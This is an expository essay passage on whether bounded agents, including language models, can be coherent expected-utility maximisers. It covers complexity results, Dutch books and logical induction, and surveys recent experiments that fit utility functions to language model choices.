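Theorem 3 was meant to be the converse, giving a fast method for every Hadwiger separable function that is itself easy to compute. As stated, it covers too many functions. For example, a farmer's fields might form a square grid, where the value of each crop depends on what grows in the neighboring fields. We can draw this grid without crossing lines, so its Hadwiger number is at most 4. Yet finding the best combination for a grid can be NP-hard. Francisco Barahona proved this in 1982 for a grid of tiny magnets in a magnetic field, and a menu of gambles can encode his problem. Camara's proof uses a lemma that fails for large grids. Fast methods do exist for graphs whose treewidth stays below a fixed number, including those for the shopper and the person choosing a city.

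### Good choices that fit no utility function

So far, the agent could have any utility function that fitted its choices. Now suppose it has a given utility function, such as the square root of its total income, that it cannot maximize quickly. It can still be coherent by maximizing an easier function instead, but Camara's Theorem 4 shows that this can turn out badly.

An agent faces 100 decisions that all depend on one roll of a 102-sided die. In decision n, it can bet either on face n or on faces 101 and 102 together, and a winning bet pays $1. Taken separately, each decision favors the two-face bet, which is twice as likely to win. An agent with an increasing additive function will therefore make that bet all 100 times. It gets $100 if either face comes up and nothing otherwise, so the expected square root of its income is 10 × 2/102, or about 0.20. If it had always made the other bet,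 it would have won exactly $1 on 100 of the 102 faces, for an expected square root of about 0.98.

With 10,000 decisions of this kind, the agent gets only about 2% of the best possible expected utility, and the share approaches zero as we add more decisions. Letting a few decisions interact doesn't help much. If a coherent agent is fast, its decisions interact so little that we can find a large group in which no two interact, and build the same bad case from that group.

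A simple greedy rule avoids the trap. It takes the decisions in order and chooses whatever adds the most expected utility to the choices already made, as if all later decisions would pay nothing. In the example, it first bets on the last two faces. Betting on them again would add (√2 − 1) × 2/102, or 0.008, while betting on face 2 would add 1/102, or 0.010. So it bets on face 2, then on a single new face each time. Its expected utility is 0.99, the highest possible on this menu.

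The greedy rule guarantees at least half of the best possible expected utility on every product menu, provided that extra income never lowers utility and has diminishing returns. Camara adapted the argument from a 1974 paper by David Johnson. When the rule passes over the ideal option, it takes one that adds at least as much expected utility at that point. Because of diminishing returns, the ideal option would not add more later either. Each choice therefore loses no more than it gains, so the best possible total is at most twice the rule's total.

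But the greedy rule is not coherent. Suppose the person who can eat one piece of fruit will get an apple if a coin lands heads, and can choose to receive a pear on heads or on tails. The rule picks tails, which guarantees her a piece of fruit, and would do so even if the pear on tails were slightly smaller. Now suppose the pear comes only on heads, and she can choose whether the apple comes on heads or tails. The rule places the apple first, and the apple alone is worth the same on either side, so the rule may pick heads. She then gets both fruits on heads and nothing on tails, although she could have had one on each side, as she preferred before. No utility function that values larger pieces of fruit fits both choices. In this case the rule also gets exactly half of the best expected utility.

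Camara calls the result a trilemma. For many given utility functions, an agent's choices can have any two of these properties but not all three: they are tractable, they are coherent, and they guarantee some fixed positive share of the best expected utility however many decisions the agent faces. These functions include the square root of total income and, more generally, every increasing function of total income that has diminishing returns and grows no faster than income raised to some power below 1. Theorem 4 does not need the exponential-time hypothesis. Its proof as written uses a bound from Theorem 2, but the weaker result that holds without the hypothesis is enough to show that a tractable, coherent agent's guaranteed share falls to zero, though perhaps more slowly.

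### What the theorems assume

In these theorems, a coherent agent has to choose optimally from every menu. In *Tractable Choice* (2023), Camara imagines an algorithm that takes a minute on 99% of menus and a year on the other 1%. An agent without a year to spare could stop it after a minute and pick something else. That would be sensible, but not coherent by the standard definition, which allows no exceptions. Camara concludes that people who object to worst-case analysis should ask for a more flexible definition of rationality rather than of tractability.

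This is a fair reply, but it limits what we can infer about behavior from the theorems. An agent that chooses optimally on 99% of menus is incoherent for Camara's purposes, yet may be almost indistinguishable from a maximizer in practice. The theorems also don't apply to any finite collection of menus, because a fast program could store the best choice from each one.

The difficulty also depends on the range of menus. The cautious investor's problem is hard because her gambles can be correlated in any way. If they were always independent, she could avoid the difficulty with a utility of −e⁻ᵗ, where t is her total income. For two incomes x and y, this equals −e⁻ˣ × e⁻ʸ, and the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. So she could minimize the average of e⁻ˣ in one decision and the average of e⁻ʸ in the other, and lose nothing by deciding separately.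 *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021) likewise shows that the preferences for which separate and joint decisions always agree depend on how rich the set of options is. But real stocks are correlated with one another, as are real wildfires, so this exception is of little use to an actual investor or insurer.

Budget limits can make even an additive utility function NP-hard to maximize, as they did for the shopper with six goods. The same is true of every symmetric additive function except a constant one. Suppose a shopper can buy tickets for many raffles that offer the same prize, each with its own price and chance of winning. Her expected utility rises in proportion to the sum of the chances she buys, so choosing the best tickets within her budget is a knapsack problem. If P ≠ NP and the menus include such budgets, a fast agent with symmetric preferences can be coherent only if it is indifferent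 between all outcomes.

Continuity is a weaker point in the case for the trilemma. When there are no ties, the greedy rule behaves like an agent that treats the first decision as infinitely more important than the second, and the second as infinitely more important than the third. This violates continuity but none of the other axioms. Camara replies that other fast methods with good guarantees break more of the axioms. For example, for the person who can eat only one piece of fruit, a method that picks gambles at random, with calculated probabilities, gets at least 63% of the best expected utility on average. However, such methods do not prove that the trilemma holds without continuity. This gap matters for the coherence argument because, as Bales pointed out, an agent can violate continuity without ever suffering a sure loss.

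We could also require only approximate maximization. An agent that always gets at least half of the best expected utility loosely maximizes its given function, even though its choices do not exactly maximize any function. For some functions, no fast agent can do very much better. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that, if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm for MAX 2-SAT can guarantee more than about 95.5% of the largest possible number of satisfied conditions. The same limit applies to the person choosing gambles on fruit, since each satisfied condition adds the same amount to the chance of getting fruit.

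"Half" the best expected utility also depends on where zero is set, and utility has no natural zero. Camara sets it at receiving nothing. Adding 100 to every utility would change no choices, but the agent that got 0.20 instead of 0.98 would then get more than 99% of the maximum.

### A dominated way of being coherent

One of Camara's results bears directly on the coherence argument and does not depend on where we set the zero of utility. Given any rule for choosing that is both coherent and fast, an agent could run it and the greedy rule on the same menu, then choose whichever of the two combinations has the higher expected value under its given utility function. The agent would do at least as well as the coherent rule on every product menu, and much better on some. It would still be fast, as long as the given function is easy to compute.

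So for the functions covered by the trilemma, every fast and coherent way of choosing is a dominated strategy, judged by the function the agent was supposed to serve. The strategy that dominates it is not coherent, because it is fast and guarantees at least half of the best expected utility. Avoiding dominated strategies can therefore make an agent with limited computing power incoherent, which is the opposite of what the coherence argument predicts. The agent's choices fit no continuous utility function of the outcomes (though, like the twitching robot's, they fit one over complete histories), but they serve its goal better than coherent choices would.

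Camara points out that an observer may therefore mistake a sophisticated agent for an irrational one. An investor who evaluates each stock in isolation can seem perfectly consistent, while one who diversifies imperfectly violates the axioms.

This weakens Omohundro's version of the argument more than Yudkowsky's. Omohundro expected an advanced AI to remove its inconsistencies because they waste resources, but here the agent would have to give up some expected utility to remove them all. Yudkowsky predicted only that people could not foresee any large, specific violation. The mistake with the apple and the pear is easy to foresee, and for the same reason it is easy for a capable agent to avoid by comparing both options before choosing. With thousands of correlated decisions, neither we nor the agent can compare all the combinations.

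Whether choices can be both coherent and tractable also depends on the agent's goal. If an AI system answers unrelated questions and its designers add up its scores, its goal is additive, and it can answer the questions one at a time without lowering its total. If the same system had to manage an insurer's risks, its best available method would probably violate the axioms on some menus.

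## Whether hidden inconsistencies can be exploited

The coherence argument depends on the premise that an agent loses something by being inconsistent. But as Bales noted, a trader can exploit an inconsistency only if he knows about it, and traders have limited computing power too. An agent may therefore lose nothing from an inconsistency that nobody can find.

### A bet on a factor

Suppose an agent sells a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if a certain 600-digit number has a prime factor below 10²⁸⁰. The number does have one, but the agent hasn't found it. Under the laws of probability, every mathematical truth has probability 1, so any price below $1 is incoherent. A buyer who can find the factor is certain to gain 60 cents. He can prove he has won by showing the factor to the agent, which can check it with a single division.

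Someone who can't find the factor doesn't know which side of the bet to take. If he buys the ticket, he may lose 40 cents. If he sells the agent such a ticket for 40 cents, he may have to pay out $1 and lose 60 cents. If 40% of the tickets that the agent prices this way pay, he breaks even on average whichever side he takes.

Nobody has published a method that can factor every number of this size in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. This is weaker protection than NP-hardness would give, because factoring isn't known to be NP-hard, so a fast method might exist even if P ≠ NP.

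The difficulty of factoring also doesn't protect the agent from whoever made up the number, who may have multiplied two large primes to get it and so already know the factors. So the agent should consider why someone wants to buy the ticket. If the only buyers are people who know a factor, the agent loses on every sale at any price below $1. A sensible agent would then refuse to sell, and an expected-utility maximizer would too, because the offer is evidence that the number has a small enough factor.

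### Conflicts that need no factoring

Suppose the agent also sells, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the number has no such factor. Anyone can then buy both tickets for 80 cents and collect $1, whether or not the number has such a factor. This is a Dutch book, and finding it takes only addition. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which looks for Dutch books against language models, concentrates on simple conflicts like this one. For example, a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite may not add up to 1, or the model may give the same event different probabilities when it is described differently.

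*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures incoherence by the profit that a trader can guarantee per dollar staked. Let pᵢ be the agent's price for a $1 ticket on event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The trader chooses stakes b₁ to bₙ whose sizes add up to at most $1, with negative stakes for bets against an event. The measure is

max over b of min over j of [b₁(M₁ⱼ − p₁) + … + bₙ(Mₙⱼ − pₙ)].

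With both tickets at 40 cents, the trader does best with a 50-cent stake on each, which means buying half of each ticket for 20 cents. He pays 40 cents in total and collects 50 cents in either outcome, so the measure is 10 cents.

Suppose the agent raises the price of the second ticket to 60 cents. The measure then falls to zero if we count both outcomes as possible. But for someone who knows the factor, only one outcome is possible, and the measure is 60 cents. So how incoherent the agent's prices are depends on how much mathematics we assume when we list the outcomes.

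Even the logical relations among the events may be hard to work out. Suppose an agent will pay 99.5 cents for a ticket on each of the 100 conditions in a 3-SAT problem, and each ticket pays $1 if its condition holds. A trader who sells the agent all 100 tickets receives $99.50. If the conditions can't all hold, at least one ticket fails, so the trader pays out at most $99 and is sure of a profit. If they can all hold, he may have to pay $100. He has to solve the problem to know whether his profit is certain. A computer can do that for 100 conditions, but if P ≠ NP, no fast method works for every longer list. In 1988 George Georgakopoulos, Dimitris Kavvadias and Christos Papadimitriou proved that testing a list of probabilities for consistency is NP-hard in general.

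An agent's prices can also conflict over time. Suppose the agent prices a ticket at 40 cents today but expects to price it at 50 cents, on average, tomorrow. A trader buys the ticket from the agent for 40 cents and charges the agent 50 cents for a promise to pay whatever the ticket's price is tomorrow. The next day he sells the ticket back at the new price and uses the money to keep his promise. He gains 10 cents without knowing anything about the event.

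*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates the most a trader can take in this way if the agent must always have enough money to cover everything it might owe. The limit is D/(1 + D) of the agent's wealth, where D is the distance between its present prediction and the average of its future ones. Here D is 0.1. An agent with $110 can sell 100 tickets for a total of $40 and buy 100 promises for a total of $50, which leaves it with exactly the $100 it might owe. It loses $10, or about 9% of its wealth. With a smaller conflict, the agent loses less each time. If D were 0.01, it would lose at most about 1%.

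### Searching a shopper's receipts

With a real shopper, a trader could start by looking for conflicts in her past purchases. The shopper described earlier, whose choices fitted no increasing utility function, paid $8 for four apples and two loaves on Monday, when apples cost $1 and loaves $2. On Tuesday, when apples cost $2 and loaves $1, she paid $10 for five apples. A trader could buy five apples at Monday's prices for $5 and sell them to her on Tuesday for $10. He could also buy four apples and two loaves at Tuesday's prices for $10 and sell them to her for $8 when Monday's prices return. He would gain $5 on the first deal and lose $2 on the second, for a net gain of $3.

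Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, divide this gain by what the shopper spent and call the result the money pump index. Here it is $3/$18, or about 17%. They applied the index to two years of food purchases by 494 American households, with 26 observations for each. The purchases of 396 households contained conflicts, but the index was typically only about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 a month. They could not rule out errors in the recorded prices as the cause.

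To test for a conflict, we can draw a diagram with a dot for each shopping trip and an arrow from one trip to another if the shopper could have afforded the second trip's bundle on the first. A conflict is a loop of arrows in which at least one of the bundles she passed up was cheaper than the one she bought. *Testing Theories of Choice Behaviour* (Smeulders, 2015) gives an efficient test, whose running time grows only with the square of the number of trips.

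But 26 trips allow about 4 × 10²⁵ possible loops, so Echenique and colleagues had to approximate the mean or median index over all the loops that are conflicts by looking only at loops of up to four trips. In a comment with the same title, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2013) showed that the exact mean and median are computationally hard to find. Finding either is as hard as counting the solutions to an NP-hard problem, which is at least as hard as deciding whether a solution exists.

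In his proof for the mean, Smeulders uses the mean to count loops, which is a problem of this kind. He adds one conflict to the data and then changes that conflict's index by a known amount. If the index rises by one percentage point and the mean rises by a hundredth of a point, there must be 100 conflicts in all. A fast way to compute the mean would therefore be a fast way to count the loops in any diagram.

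Finding the worst conflict is much easier. Smeulders's program took a few seconds for all 494 households, and among those with conflicts, the worst one averaged about 9% of the spending involved. The search is fast because a route that passes the same trip twice can be cut into two smaller loops, at least one of which must have an index as high as the whole route's. So the program doesn't have to keep track of which trips it has already visited, as it would in the travelling-salesman problem, where a route must visit every city exactly once.

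Other questions about the same receipts are intractable, such as how few purchases we would have to set aside to make the rest consistent. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues prove in *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests* that finding the largest consistent set of purchases is NP-hard, and that if P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee finding a consistent set even a fixed fraction of that size. So although a trader can find the most profitable conflict quickly, an adviser who wants to correct as few purchases as possible may face an intractable problem.

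These results concern a finite list of past purchases. To make money, the trader also needs the shopper to repeat her choices, and Echenique and colleagues treat their trader as fictional. To find conflicts among choices she has not yet made, he has to decide which menus to offer her, and there may be far too many to try.

### A market with limited traders

We could therefore require only that an agent avoid losses that a limited trader could find. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) develops this idea for beliefs about mathematics. In its setup, a reasoner posts a price every day for each mathematical sentence and has to buy or sell tickets at that price. A ticket pays $1 if the sentence is true. Meanwhile, a slow process, such as mathematicians checking proofs, adds theorems to a public list.

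A trader is a program that places orders each day. It is efficient if its running time on day n is polynomial in n. Its orders may change only gradually as the prices change. Without this rule, traders could profit at any price from the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents", by buying it below 50 cents, when it is true, and selling it at any other price, when it is false.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed a fixed limit but its possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a proof appears on day 10. A trader that buys one ticket a day never risks more than $5, and after the proof it gains 50 cents every day. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader exploits the market.

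Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this criterion. On day n, it runs the first n programs from a list of all efficient traders. It limits how much each trader can lose, combines their orders, giving less weight to traders further down the list, and searches for prices at which the combined orders can gain almost nothing. The algorithm eventually runs every efficient trader, so none of them can exploit the prices.

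In the limit of infinitely many days, the prices become coherent probabilities. The reasoner also learns useful patterns along the way. For example, if no efficient program can predict distant digits of π, the reasoner learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular distant digit is a 7.

To apply this to factoring, suppose the reasoner prices a ticket on a new, longer number each day. If 40% of the numbers have a small enough factor and no efficient trader can tell which, the prices settle near 40 cents. A trader who finds the factors by a slow search can still win 60 cents on many of these tickets, but he isn't efficient, so his winnings don't violate the criterion.

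Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It wastes computing time, and they prove that no program can calculate how long any such reasoner will take to recognize a theorem. Suppose a program could calculate a deadline by which the price of a sentence must pass 99 cents if it is a theorem, another for 99.9 cents, and so on. We could then look for a proof of the sentence while watching its price. If the sentence is a theorem, we eventually find a proof. If it isn't, its price stays some distance below $1 forever and eventually misses a deadline. We could therefore decide whether any sentence is a theorem, which is known to be impossible for any program.

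*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory puts no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no usable estimate of the computing it needs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to unproved statements.

### Testing promises

Logical induction gives an agent beliefs but no rule for choosing actions. The agent could maximize expected utility using the market's probabilities, but then its wrong beliefs about options it doesn't take might never be corrected. For example, it might wrongly believe that opening a certain door would be a disaster. It never opens the door, so tickets on what would happen if it did never pay out, and traders can't profit by correcting the price.

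*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) instead begins with choices. In each of a series of decisions, the agent picks an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the reward. The agent also considers a set of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The theory has two requirements.

1. In the long run, the agent's estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
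2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further short of the promises.

Suppose that in each round the agent can take either a sure amount or a ticket that pays 1 if a remote binary digit of π is 1. Bayesian decision theory requires the agent to calculate the digit, which may be impossible in practice. Now consider a hypothesis that always recommends the ticket and promises 0.49. If nobody can predict the digits, the ticket pays 0.5 on average, which is more than the promised amount, when the agent tests the hypothesis. The agent must therefore come to expect at least 0.49, and the first requirement means it must also earn that much. Hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on push its estimate up to 0.5. With ever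 rarer exceptions, the agent ends up taking the ticket when the sure amount is below 0.5 and the sure amount when it is above 0.5.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such an agent resists money pumps in the long run. If a fast program can always identify an option with a guaranteed reward, the agent's average reward ends up at least as high as the average guarantee. But to do this for every hypothesis that runs within a given time limit, the agent needs more time than that limit.

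The two theories recover different parts of expected-utility theory.

| | Logical induction | Bounded inductive rationality |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Probabilities of mathematical sentences | Choices and estimates of their rewards |
| What it recovers | Coherent probabilities | Valuing unpredictable gambles at their average reward |
| In what limit | As the number of days goes to infinity | On average over infinitely many decisions |
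| What it leaves out | A rule for choosing | Coherent probabilities, and planning for later decisions |

Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether they can strengthen their requirements to yield the kind of coherence that logical induction provides. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived a utility function from the agent's preferences. Both of these theories instead assume a scale of value, which is dollars in logical induction and rewards in the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues.

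### Is an unexploitable agent coherent enough?

These theories suggest a modest version of the coherence argument. If no trader with similar computing power can exploit an agent, its remaining inconsistencies might seem harmless.

But an agent can lose from an inconsistency even without a trader. The shopper with the conflicting purchases could have bought the five apples on Monday and the four apples and two loaves on Tuesday. She would have had the same food for $15 instead of $18, so she wasted the $3 that a trader could have taken. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) proves more generally that the amount a trader can pump from a consumer equals the least utility, measured in money, that she could have wasted across all possible utility functions.

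Mathematical mistakes can cause harm in the same way. If an engineer stops a long calculation early and wrongly concludes that a bridge will hold, the bridge may fall even though nobody has bet on it. A trader would pick out the bridges that the engineer had misjudged, but when nobody is exploiting the mistakes, the damage depends on how often they come up.

Someone more capable may still exploit an agent that its equals can't. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly, so a trader with a big enough one could win money from an agent that no ordinary efficient trader can exploit. Yudkowsky expects that people won't be able to foresee any large mistake by an advanced AI, but a more powerful AI might. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes using limited Dutch books to train language models, but this training can penalize only the conflicts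 that the search for Dutch books finds, so a more capable search might find others.

A stronger agent may also be able to predict a weaker one. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a choice between a sure reward of 1/2 and an option that pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure reward, and 0 otherwise. Whichever option a predictable agent takes, the other would have paid more. Their agent learns to take the sure 1/2 almost every time, which protects it from the predictor even though the other option would have paid more.

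The guarantees are weakest for individual decisions. If we replace a logical inductor's prices for the first billion days with any others, the result still meets the criterion, because a trader can make only a limited profit in that time. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent could choose badly in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on forever. It would make only seven such mistakes in its first million decisions, and their effect on its average reward would shrink to nothing. But both theories assume that there will always be another round, so their guarantees offer little protection if one of the bad choices is a decision the agent cannot recover from.

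## What AI systems choose and what they compute

Researchers can offer an AI system thousands of choices and check whether one utility function fits them. They can also look inside a neural network for signs that it searches for the best option. We need both kinds of evidence, because agents with different decision rules can make all the same choices, as Ann and Bob did.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

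Most of the recent experiments on choice use large language models, neural networks trained to predict and write text. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 of these models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options, then calculated the percentage of answers that favored each outcome in a pair.

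To turn these percentages into utilities, they assumed that the utility of an outcome x varies from one answer to the next. It follows a bell curve with an average of μ(x) and a spread of σ(x), and the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The chance that it picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A computer looks for the averages and spreads that best match the observed percentages.

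For example, suppose a model picks a parrot over a kayak 84% of the time, and a kayak over a mug 84% of the time. If σ² is 0.5 for each option, the square root of the sum of any two variances is 1, so each gap in average utility must be about 1, since Φ(1) is 0.84. The gap between the parrot and the mug is then about 2, so the model should pick the parrot over the mug 98% of the time. If it usually picks the mug instead, no utilities will fit all three percentages well.

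Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities predicted new choices better for larger models. They also calculated how often a model's preferences among three randomly drawn outcomes would form a cycle. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, but the largest models would produce one less than 1% of the time. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its prizes, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

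This is evidence for the prediction that more capable systems will look more like maximizers, but one of the study's results is evidence against it. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, discounted future money along a hyperbolic curve, and this kind of curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Suppose an agent values money that is t months away at 1/(1 + 0.1t) of its amount. It will take $1,000 now over $1,150 in two months, which it values at $958. But it will choose $1,150 in 14 months over $1,000 in 12 months, because it values these at $479 and $455. If it keeps using the same curve, it will switch to preferring the $1,000 within a year. The experiment compared only immediate payments with delayed ones, so it did not test whether the models would switch in this way.

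### Asking in a different way

The fitted utilities suggested that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked it about every pair of 11 countries using two rating scales. GPT-4o again ranked the countries unequally on a four-point scale, which forced it to favor one side, but it chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

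GPT-4o's neutral answers are coherent, because a function that gives all 11 countries the same value fits them. GPT-4o may also have had a preferential gap, like the one between the egg and the album, and the word "preference" allows for that. But the utilities fitted to forced choices do not predict the neutral answers, so to predict GPT-4o's answers, an observer also has to know how the question will be asked.

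Khan and colleagues found similar shifts in five models on 180 survey questions. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between people in different countries.

Mazeika and colleagues have a reasonable explanation for some effects of the order in which options are presented. A model that has no preference but must answer "A" or "B" might always answer "A". Averaging over both orders turns this habit into a 50–50 split, and they found that this averaging made the utilities fit much better.

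This explanation works less well for a test by Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, using violations of seven moral principles. Each model compared examples at six levels of severity, with the options in both orders, which made 60 sets of choices. In 36 sets, the model's more likely answer on every pair fit some ranking of the principles. In only eight sets, the model gave the answer that fit the ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

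Even a perfect ranking can come from a rule that has nothing to do with morality. If the experimenter writes the seven principles in a column and mentions the higher one first in each pair, a model that always picks the first option will rank them from top to bottom. Reversing the order within each pair will reverse that ranking. One of the models, Grok, reversed its ranking almost completely in one case.

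Wasson and colleagues took the first word or symbol of the model's reply as its answer, so the model couldn't reason before choosing. Models that reason first may be more consistent, so these results apply only to answers given without reasoning.

### What averages hide

Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, which gave four of the five models a consistent ranking. The four rankings were very similar. A small example shows how this can happen. The table gives the chance that a model picks the first option in each pair.

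| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Set 2 | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

In the first set, the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the second, it prefers A to C, C to B, and B to A. Both sets of preferences are circular, but the averages rank A above B and B above C. Wasson and colleagues averaged over examples of different severity, and there may be good reason to rank severe and mild wrongs differently. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over different presentations of the same two outcomes, which is easier to defend, but a consistent average doesn't show that the model is consistent in each use.

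Averaging can also produce circular preferences, as it did for the company board whose members each had a consistent ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, think that something like this happens in language models, which learn from the writing of millions of people with different values. They tested seven models on jokes, moral dilemmas, the populations of American cities and the half-lives of atoms. In one dilemma, the small model gpt-oss-20b would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but would strongly prefer to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

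If random noise around a single ranking explained such results, a model that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C at least as strongly as it prefers A to B or B to C. Every model tested broke this rule by more than chance would allow, even when comparing city populations, which have a correct order. A mixture of several consistent rankings, with the model using one at random each time, often predicted its choices better than a single noisy ranking did.

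The rule assumes that the noise is equally large for every option, while Mazeika and colleagues let σ differ between outcomes. Their model can therefore fit some choices that violate the rule. It can't fit a circle like the one in the dilemma, though, because it always gives the outcome with the higher average utility more than a 50% chance of being chosen.

If a model switches between rankings, each answer may fit some utility function even though no single function fits them all. A trader dealing with many copies of the model could then profit from the differences between their rankings, as he could with two copies of Thornley's agent.

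### Does coherence improve with capability?

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, required 20 models to start on the tasks they chose, because people often say they want one thing and then choose another. The models chose between questions to answer and between tasks from different occupations. On the questions, more capable models had fewer circular preferences (the correlation between capability and the chance of a circle was −0.67). This agrees with Mazeika and colleagues' result, which came from different models and choices.

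Some weaker models strongly favored whichever option appeared first or second, which accounts for part of the trend. Without them, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions and only −0.25 for the occupational tasks, and the second figure could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer to keep these models in the analysis, since a preference that depends on position is incoherent whatever its cause. That seems right if we want to know whether someone could exploit the model, because a seller who knows that it tends to take the first option can put the worst deal first.

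Models with a strong position bias fall short of what Yudkowsky expects of advanced AI, since people can foresee their inconsistencies. GPT-5.2 came closest among the models that Wasson and colleagues tested, but reversing the options still changed its ranking, or whether it had one, at three of the six levels of severity. These experiments included none of the strongest models available in December 2026, so they don't show whether the newest models would do better.

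A trader can also use prices to look for conflicts. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked language models how much a person would pay for various things and found that no single utility function could faithfully reproduce the answers. Suppose a model estimates that its owner would pay $20 for a lamp, $12 for a clock, and $15 to exchange the clock for the lamp. A trader could sell it the clock and then make the exchange, and the owner would pay $27 in total for a lamp it estimated at $20.

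### From choices to actions

A utility function that predicts a model's choices may not predict its other behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and correctly predicted 94.4% of new choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and other texts for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each task, they compared an entry written for an outcome the model ranked high with one for an outcome it ranked low.

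If the models were trying to bring about the outcomes they preferred, they should have worked harder for them. But judges who did not know which entry was which chose the high-ranked one only 51.2% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The models were able to do better work, since judges preferred their entries 76.8% of the time when Zhou and Ackerman added a strong appeal for effort to the instructions.

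The models wrote worse when the sponsor offered to fund something harmful, so they did not ignore the sponsor altogether, even if they knew it was imaginary. Developers may also have trained them to write well whatever the result, in which case the fitted function omits something that affects their behavior more than the outcomes do. Either way, the function summarizes one kind of choice, and we need further evidence before using it to predict another.

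In other experiments, beliefs and preferences do combine to predict actions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of succeeding at a task and to decide whether to accept a contract for it. Their decisions were roughly those of an expected-utility maximizer with the same estimates. Even a model that maximized expected utility perfectly could lose money if its estimates were poor. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) also compared models' choices with their stated beliefs, but found that the choices fell noticeably short of maximizing expected utility.

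Asking for beliefs separately can also help us tell apart agents like Ann and Bob. According to *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), the probabilities that models state are fairly good measures of the beliefs behind their actions, especially in highly capable models.

### Harder questions and longer menus

Nearly all the choices so far were between two options that a model could read in a few seconds. Complexity results give no reason to expect such choices to be difficult, since even a shopper facing thousands of goods could easily compare two bundles. To learn whether models' choices stay coherent on harder problems, we have to vary the difficulty.

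Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this for questions with known answers. They asked each question at least 30 times and divided the model's error into bias, which measures how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance, which measures how much its answers differ from one another. They define

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0. A model whose answers scatter around the right one scores 1.

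They tested several models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was not only because harder questions take longer. Among attempts at the same question, errors were much more incoherent in the longer attempts than in the shorter ones, although accuracy was about the same.

In the Qwen3 family of models, the errors of larger models were less incoherent on easy questions. They were more incoherent on the hardest questions, though this trend was noisy.

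Error-incoherence is variance's share of the total error, so a higher score doesn't mean that larger models were less reliable. For example, a small model with a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10 would score 25%, and a large one with 0.01 and 0.04 would score 80%, even though the large model makes far less error and its answers vary less. A high score also doesn't mean that a model violates the axioms. The measure compares answers with a target that the researchers chose, so it shows how a model falls short of a given utility function but doesn't test whether some other function would fit.

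Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to fail through unpredictable accidents than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. Their data support this for tasks with a clear and correct target, but they acknowledge that consistent errors could dominate if developers trained a system toward the wrong target. Scattered errors also fit Yudkowsky's prediction, because people could not predict any particular error.

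Adding options also makes a choice harder. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave mostly small models questions with one right answer and between 5 and 160 options. Accuracy fell as the number of options grew, across tasks and model families, even when the models reasoned step by step. The added length did not fully explain the drop, because adding thousands of words of irrelevant material did not have the same effect. With more options, models became worse at switching from an early option to a better one that came later.

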